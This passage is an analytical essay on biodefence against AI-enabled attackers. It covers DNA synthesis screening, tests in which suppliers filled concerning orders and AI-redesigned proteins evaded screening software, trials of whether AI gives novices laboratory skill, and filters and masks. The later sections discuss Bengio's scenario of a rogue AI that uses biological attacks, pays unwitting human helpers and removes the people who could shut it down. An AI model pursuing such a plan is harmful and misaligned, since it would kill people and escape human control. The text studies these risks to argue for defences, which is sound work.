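Spam filtering succeeds partly because spammers need millions of deliveries to make a few sales. An attacker who needs to break into only one computer is in a much better position. The Storm botnet's postcard emails infected one computer for every 229,000 sent, which would have cost about $18 per computer at the retail price of sending spam. But those victims were random, and an attacker trying to break into a particular laboratory or power company would have to send a more convincing message.

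Email providers can also tolerate filtering mistakes because most of the unwanted messages that get through do little damage. Gmail keeps operating even though 15 million of them reach inboxes each day. If just one in a billion of those messages caused a catastrophe, one would happen about every 67 days.

Fast feedback helps least against an attacker who needs only one success. A filter that recognizes a campaign after a thousand copies protects 99.9% of recipients if the attacker sends a million, but none if the attacker sends one. The attacker can also open accounts with the same provider and test messages on them until one gets through, though the provider can learn from these tests if it notices them.

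The central position of large email providers is the advantage most likely to carry over, and it gives optimists a good argument. In early 2009 spam outnumbered legitimate email by about three to one, but a few companies handled enough of the mail to block most spam for everyone. Defenders therefore did not need to outnumber the spammers or teach every user to recognize a scam. If AI gives such companies better filters, billions of people will benefit without doing anything.

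Spam filtering works only if the attack has to pass through the companies that run the filters. Kaspersky reports that scammers already use email to draw people into phone calls and messaging apps. It also reports that they hide links in QR codes so that victims open them on phones, which may be less protected than office computers. A rogue AI could skip email altogether.

When attackers can't bypass the gatekeeper, the most useful defenses are those that work without an earlier example of the attack. Gmail, for instance, requires senders to authenticate their email from the first message. This doesn't stop a criminal with a genuine account, but it does stop some new kinds of attack.

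## Biological attacks: detection, screening and the time to respond

A spammer has to send every message, but someone who releases a contagious disease only has to cause the first few infections. Each infected person can pass the disease on, so the harm keeps growing after the attacker has stopped or been caught. Meanwhile, the defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, and then develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine or treatment.

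If an outbreak starts with c cases and the number doubles every d days, the number of cases after t days is

c × 2^(t/d)

If ten cases double every five days, they become 640 after 30 days, about 41,000 after 60, and 10.5 million after 100. At that pace, everyone on Earth would be infected within about 150 days. Real outbreaks slow before then because fewer people are left to infect and people start avoiding one another.

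In this example, every five days that defenders save halves the number of cases. If they notice the outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of 10, they lose 33 days. Slowing the spread helps even more. If cases doubled every ten days instead of every five, there would be about 10,000 cases after 100 days, a thousandth as many. An enormous advantage in AI researchers therefore helps defenders only to the extent that it lets them detect the outbreak earlier, slow its spread or develop a treatment or vaccine sooner.

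### Where the days go

COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any new vaccine before them. The times in the table start from 11 January 2020, because scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence by then.

| Day | What happened | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design | Analysis, building on years of earlier research |
| 65 | The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine | Making the doses and checking their safety |
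| 198 | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech began their large trials | Smaller trials to test safety and find the right dose |
| 303 | Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked | Waiting for enough volunteers to catch the disease |
| 326 | Britain became the first country to authorize the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | Final safety data and official review |

Moderna's vaccine took two days to design, so a million AI researchers who designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. The largest trial could not finish until enough volunteers had fallen ill. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 volunteers, and their final result rested on the 170 who caught COVID-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo. The trial could have reached that number of cases sooner with more volunteers, but not with more analysts.

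AI could speed up other parts, such as choosing trial sites, checking data, writing applications to regulators and planning production. If such work took 60 of the 326 days and AI did it ten times as fast, the vaccine would have been ready on day 272. That would have saved many lives in the real pandemic, which governments had slowed, but in the example of unchecked spread, nearly everyone would have been infected months before then.

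An authorized vaccine also has to be manufactured, delivered and given to people. A year after Britain authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine. Shortages of manufacturing capacity, freezers and nurses, along with export restrictions, delayed vaccination for the rest.

In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines ready to authorize and manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. That would cut the time it took for COVID-19 by more than two-thirds. Meeting the target depends on doing much of the work before an outbreak, by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping trial networks and factories ready. A large AI research workforce looks most valuable for this advance work, because it would have years instead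 of days.

Even so, a hundred days is long enough for ten cases to become ten million. The mission would prevent most of the harm only if other measures slowed the disease in the meantime. Vaccines for some diseases are also very hard to develop, and researchers have been trying to make one for HIV for four decades.

### Checking orders for DNA

Because responding takes so long, defenders would rather stop an attacker from obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this step a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule.

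A supplier can check both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and staff investigate any match. Many matches are innocent, since vaccine developers need such material too. Guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, therefore recommends verifying that everyone who will receive the material has a legitimate use for it. Companies began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

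Screening is a weakest-link defense, because a careful supplier can't make up for a careless one. In 2023, researchers at MIT tested 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, by placing orders that should have raised concern. Thirty-six suppliers filled them. The customer was a real biosecurity organization, which may have reassured some of the suppliers, and the material was harmless as delivered. Still, these suppliers were not much of an obstacle. A thousand more AI systems checking orders at the two careful suppliers would not have stopped the other 36 from filling theirs.

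The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) adds that outsiders should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught, compared with about 5% in the MIT test. An attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid that risk by ordering from one of them. Since a supplier can report a suspicious order to the police, an attacker who is caught once may not be able to try again.

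AI has made it harder to recognize dangerous orders. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* (Wittmann et al., 2025). The team used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and tested whether suppliers' software would still flag them. The software missed thousands of the variants. The team warned its makers before publishing, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't known how many would have been harmful.

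The repair went well, partly because many suppliers use the same few screening programs, so one update could protect them all. But the update protects only suppliers who install it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to predict which entirely new proteins would be dangerous.

### The new American rules

On 5 November 2026 the White House turned voluntary screening into a requirement for researchers with federal life sciences funding, who will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, these suppliers must send orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New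 benchtop machines will have to block any job that an approved service has not cleared, except for limited offline use under set conditions.

The rules take full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a reason to police their own staff, which the earlier system of suppliers vouching for themselves did not.

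The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that screen. The policy also doesn't apply outside the United States or to benchtop machines already in use, according to Wang (2026) in *China Science Daily*, and NIST isn't guaranteed enough money to run the system.

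Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend the rules to every supplier. Many of the companies that would have to comply support the change. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Such a law would help responsible suppliers because their competitors could no longer save money by skipping the checks.

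Rules for the American market could also spread abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. Gmail's rules for bulk senders worked similarly. But a supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive.

Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening, admit that technical progress could one day make it less robust than they had hoped. They are already working on ways to adapt it and funding work on other control points, such as companies that do laboratory work for clients. Screening seems well worth having because it is cheap and catches people who make mistakes, but it can't be the only barrier.

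### Why there have been so few attacks

Few biological attacks are on record, and most of them failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with biological weapons, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The cult did kill people with sarin, a nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

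In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. He died before he could be tried, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker's job was to help defend against anthrax, and that job had given him the skill and access to carry out the attack.

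Several factors probably explain why there have been so few biological attacks. Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and those who do can usually get guns or explosives more easily than biological weapons. Biological work takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a book. A group that tries to learn it needs time, space and equipment, and risks being noticed. Would-be attackers may also fear catching the disease themselves.

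AI doesn't change all of these. It doesn't give anyone a motive, and guns remain easy to get in many places. But it could supply missing skill, which seems to have been Aum's main barrier, since the cult had the motive, the money and the time.

### Testing whether AI supplies the skill

The best test of this so far is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

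The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked alone, with harmless materials, and received training only in safety and in using AI. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

| | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
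| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI did not help novices finish, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analyzing genetic sequences, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors.

The trial doesn't rule out substantial help from AI, though. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

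The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and did each task separately instead of completing a whole project. Almost everyone failed anyway, which is good evidence that the need for practical skill still protected us in 2025.

AI helped novices much more in tests done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets where the two were compared. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, months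 before the laboratory trial showed so little benefit.

Models have improved a great deal since the trial. The nonprofit SecureBio reported that an unreleased model it tested in 2026 beat every earlier model on its virology exam. OpenAI said at the release of its August 2026 models that it treats them as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company uses that label for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and adds safeguards accordingly. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning exercises with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable.

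None of these newer tests involved laboratory work, so they can't show whether the gap between knowing and doing has closed. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who might gain more from AI help than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that have directed laboratory robots through routine procedures. Such systems could eventually replace some of the practical skill.

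Skill is only one barrier, and forecasters seem to think the others matter a lot. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial that found AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak, which would be serious but is much less than a fivefold increase.

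### Whether fear restrains attackers

Bengio thinks armies seldom use biological weapons mainly because they can't be sure of staying safe themselves. Even an attacker with a cure could lose that protection if the pathogen mutated. A rogue AI that wanted to eliminate humanity wouldn't face this risk, because it can't catch a disease. If he is right, the small number of past attacks is weak evidence of what such an AI would do.

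Fear of infection is probably only one of several reasons biological attacks have been rare. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so attackers who use it are unlikely to start an epidemic that reaches them, yet anthrax attacks are rare too. The danger did not deter Aum, which failed for other reasons. The other restraints, especially the difficulty of the work, would also apply to an AI.

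A rogue AI would also depend on people at first to run the power stations, repair the data centers and make the chips. If it killed most people too early, it would soon stop working, which gives it a strong reason for restraint. But Bengio expects this reason to weaken as robots improve, and he argues that an AI able to do physical work through robots would have a clear incentive to get rid of the people who could turn it off.

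Without robots, an AI would need people to do its laboratory work, and they could fall ill, become suspicious or go to the police. Bengio replies that these helpers may not know what they are helping with. He suggests that criminals would carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying them. That seems plausible for delivering a package, but much less plausible for months of skilled biological work. Each additional helper also makes the plan more likely to leak, so the need for human helpers provides real protection for now.

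Bengio's argument removes one reason to assume that an AI would be as cautious as armies have been, though it doesn't show that a biological attack by an AI is likely. Fear of infection might lead a human attacker to choose a disease that is easy to contain, but an AI without that fear would not have this reason to limit the attack.

### Protection against an unknown disease

Vaccines, tests and most drugs work only against a disease that somebody has already identified. Clean air and good masks work without that knowledge, so people can have them in place before an attack. Buterin favors this approach.

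If each infected person infects R others on average, and defenders block a share b of those infections, the average falls to R × (1 − b). The outbreak shrinks once this is below 1, so with R = 2.5, defenders need to block more than 60% of infections. They can combine several measures to do this. The table shows how many people would be infected in the tenth round of an outbreak that began with ten cases, if each measure blocks 30% of the infections that the others miss.

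| Measures in place | People each case infects | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | about 95,000 |
| One | 1.75 | about 2,700 |
| Two | 1.2 | about 76 |
| Three | 0.86 | about 2 |

Cleaning indoor air favors the majority much more than DNA screening does, because ordinary people and organizations can all contribute. An outbreak becomes only slightly harder to control if one school refuses to take part, whereas a single DNA supplier that won't screen its orders can undo the work of all the others.

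Air cleaning can also be cheap. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air, so raising that supply from one roomful an hour to five removes about 80% of the virus. In a standard model of airborne infection, this would lower a 30% chance of infection to about 7%. A homemade cleaner built from a box fan and several furnace filters costs about $75 in parts and can supply the four extra roomfuls an hour in a typical classroom. At that price, three million cleaners, about one for every public school teacher in the United States, would cost $225 million, plus electricity and new filters.

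There is very good evidence that filters remove particles, but weaker evidence on how many infections they prevent in daily life, because people also catch diseases at home and from someone standing close to them. Filters don't protect against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

Masks protect people at close range. An N95 mask filters out at least 95% of the particles in the standard test, if it fits. But in early 2020 the US national stockpile held only about 12 million N95s, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable rubber respirators last much longer. If they cost $30 each, the government could provide one to each of 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion. Those workers could keep power, water and food supplies running during an outbreak with no known treatment.

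Somebody still has to notice the outbreak, and sewage monitoring can help because many infected people shed a pathogen's genetic material before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. Most American monitoring sites test only for particular known diseases. A laboratory can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for new sequences that are becoming more common. In the opening example, detecting the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 32,000 would give people 25 more days to respond.

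Large numbers of AI systems would be well suited to analyzing these samples. Sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has catalogued, so a system that flags everything unfamiliar would produce many false alarms. Bengio lists detecting pathogens as one way good AI could strengthen our defenses, though he wouldn't rely on it alone. But sequencing costs money, samples have to reach a laboratory, and a warning is useful only if health officials act on it.

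The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity*, published in June 2026, describes the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes building up monitoring, medical response and supply chains so that an attacker has less to gain. That could discourage a government or terrorist group that wants a particular result, but not an attacker who simply wants to kill as many people as possible. Filters, masks and early warnings would still reduce deaths from such an attack.
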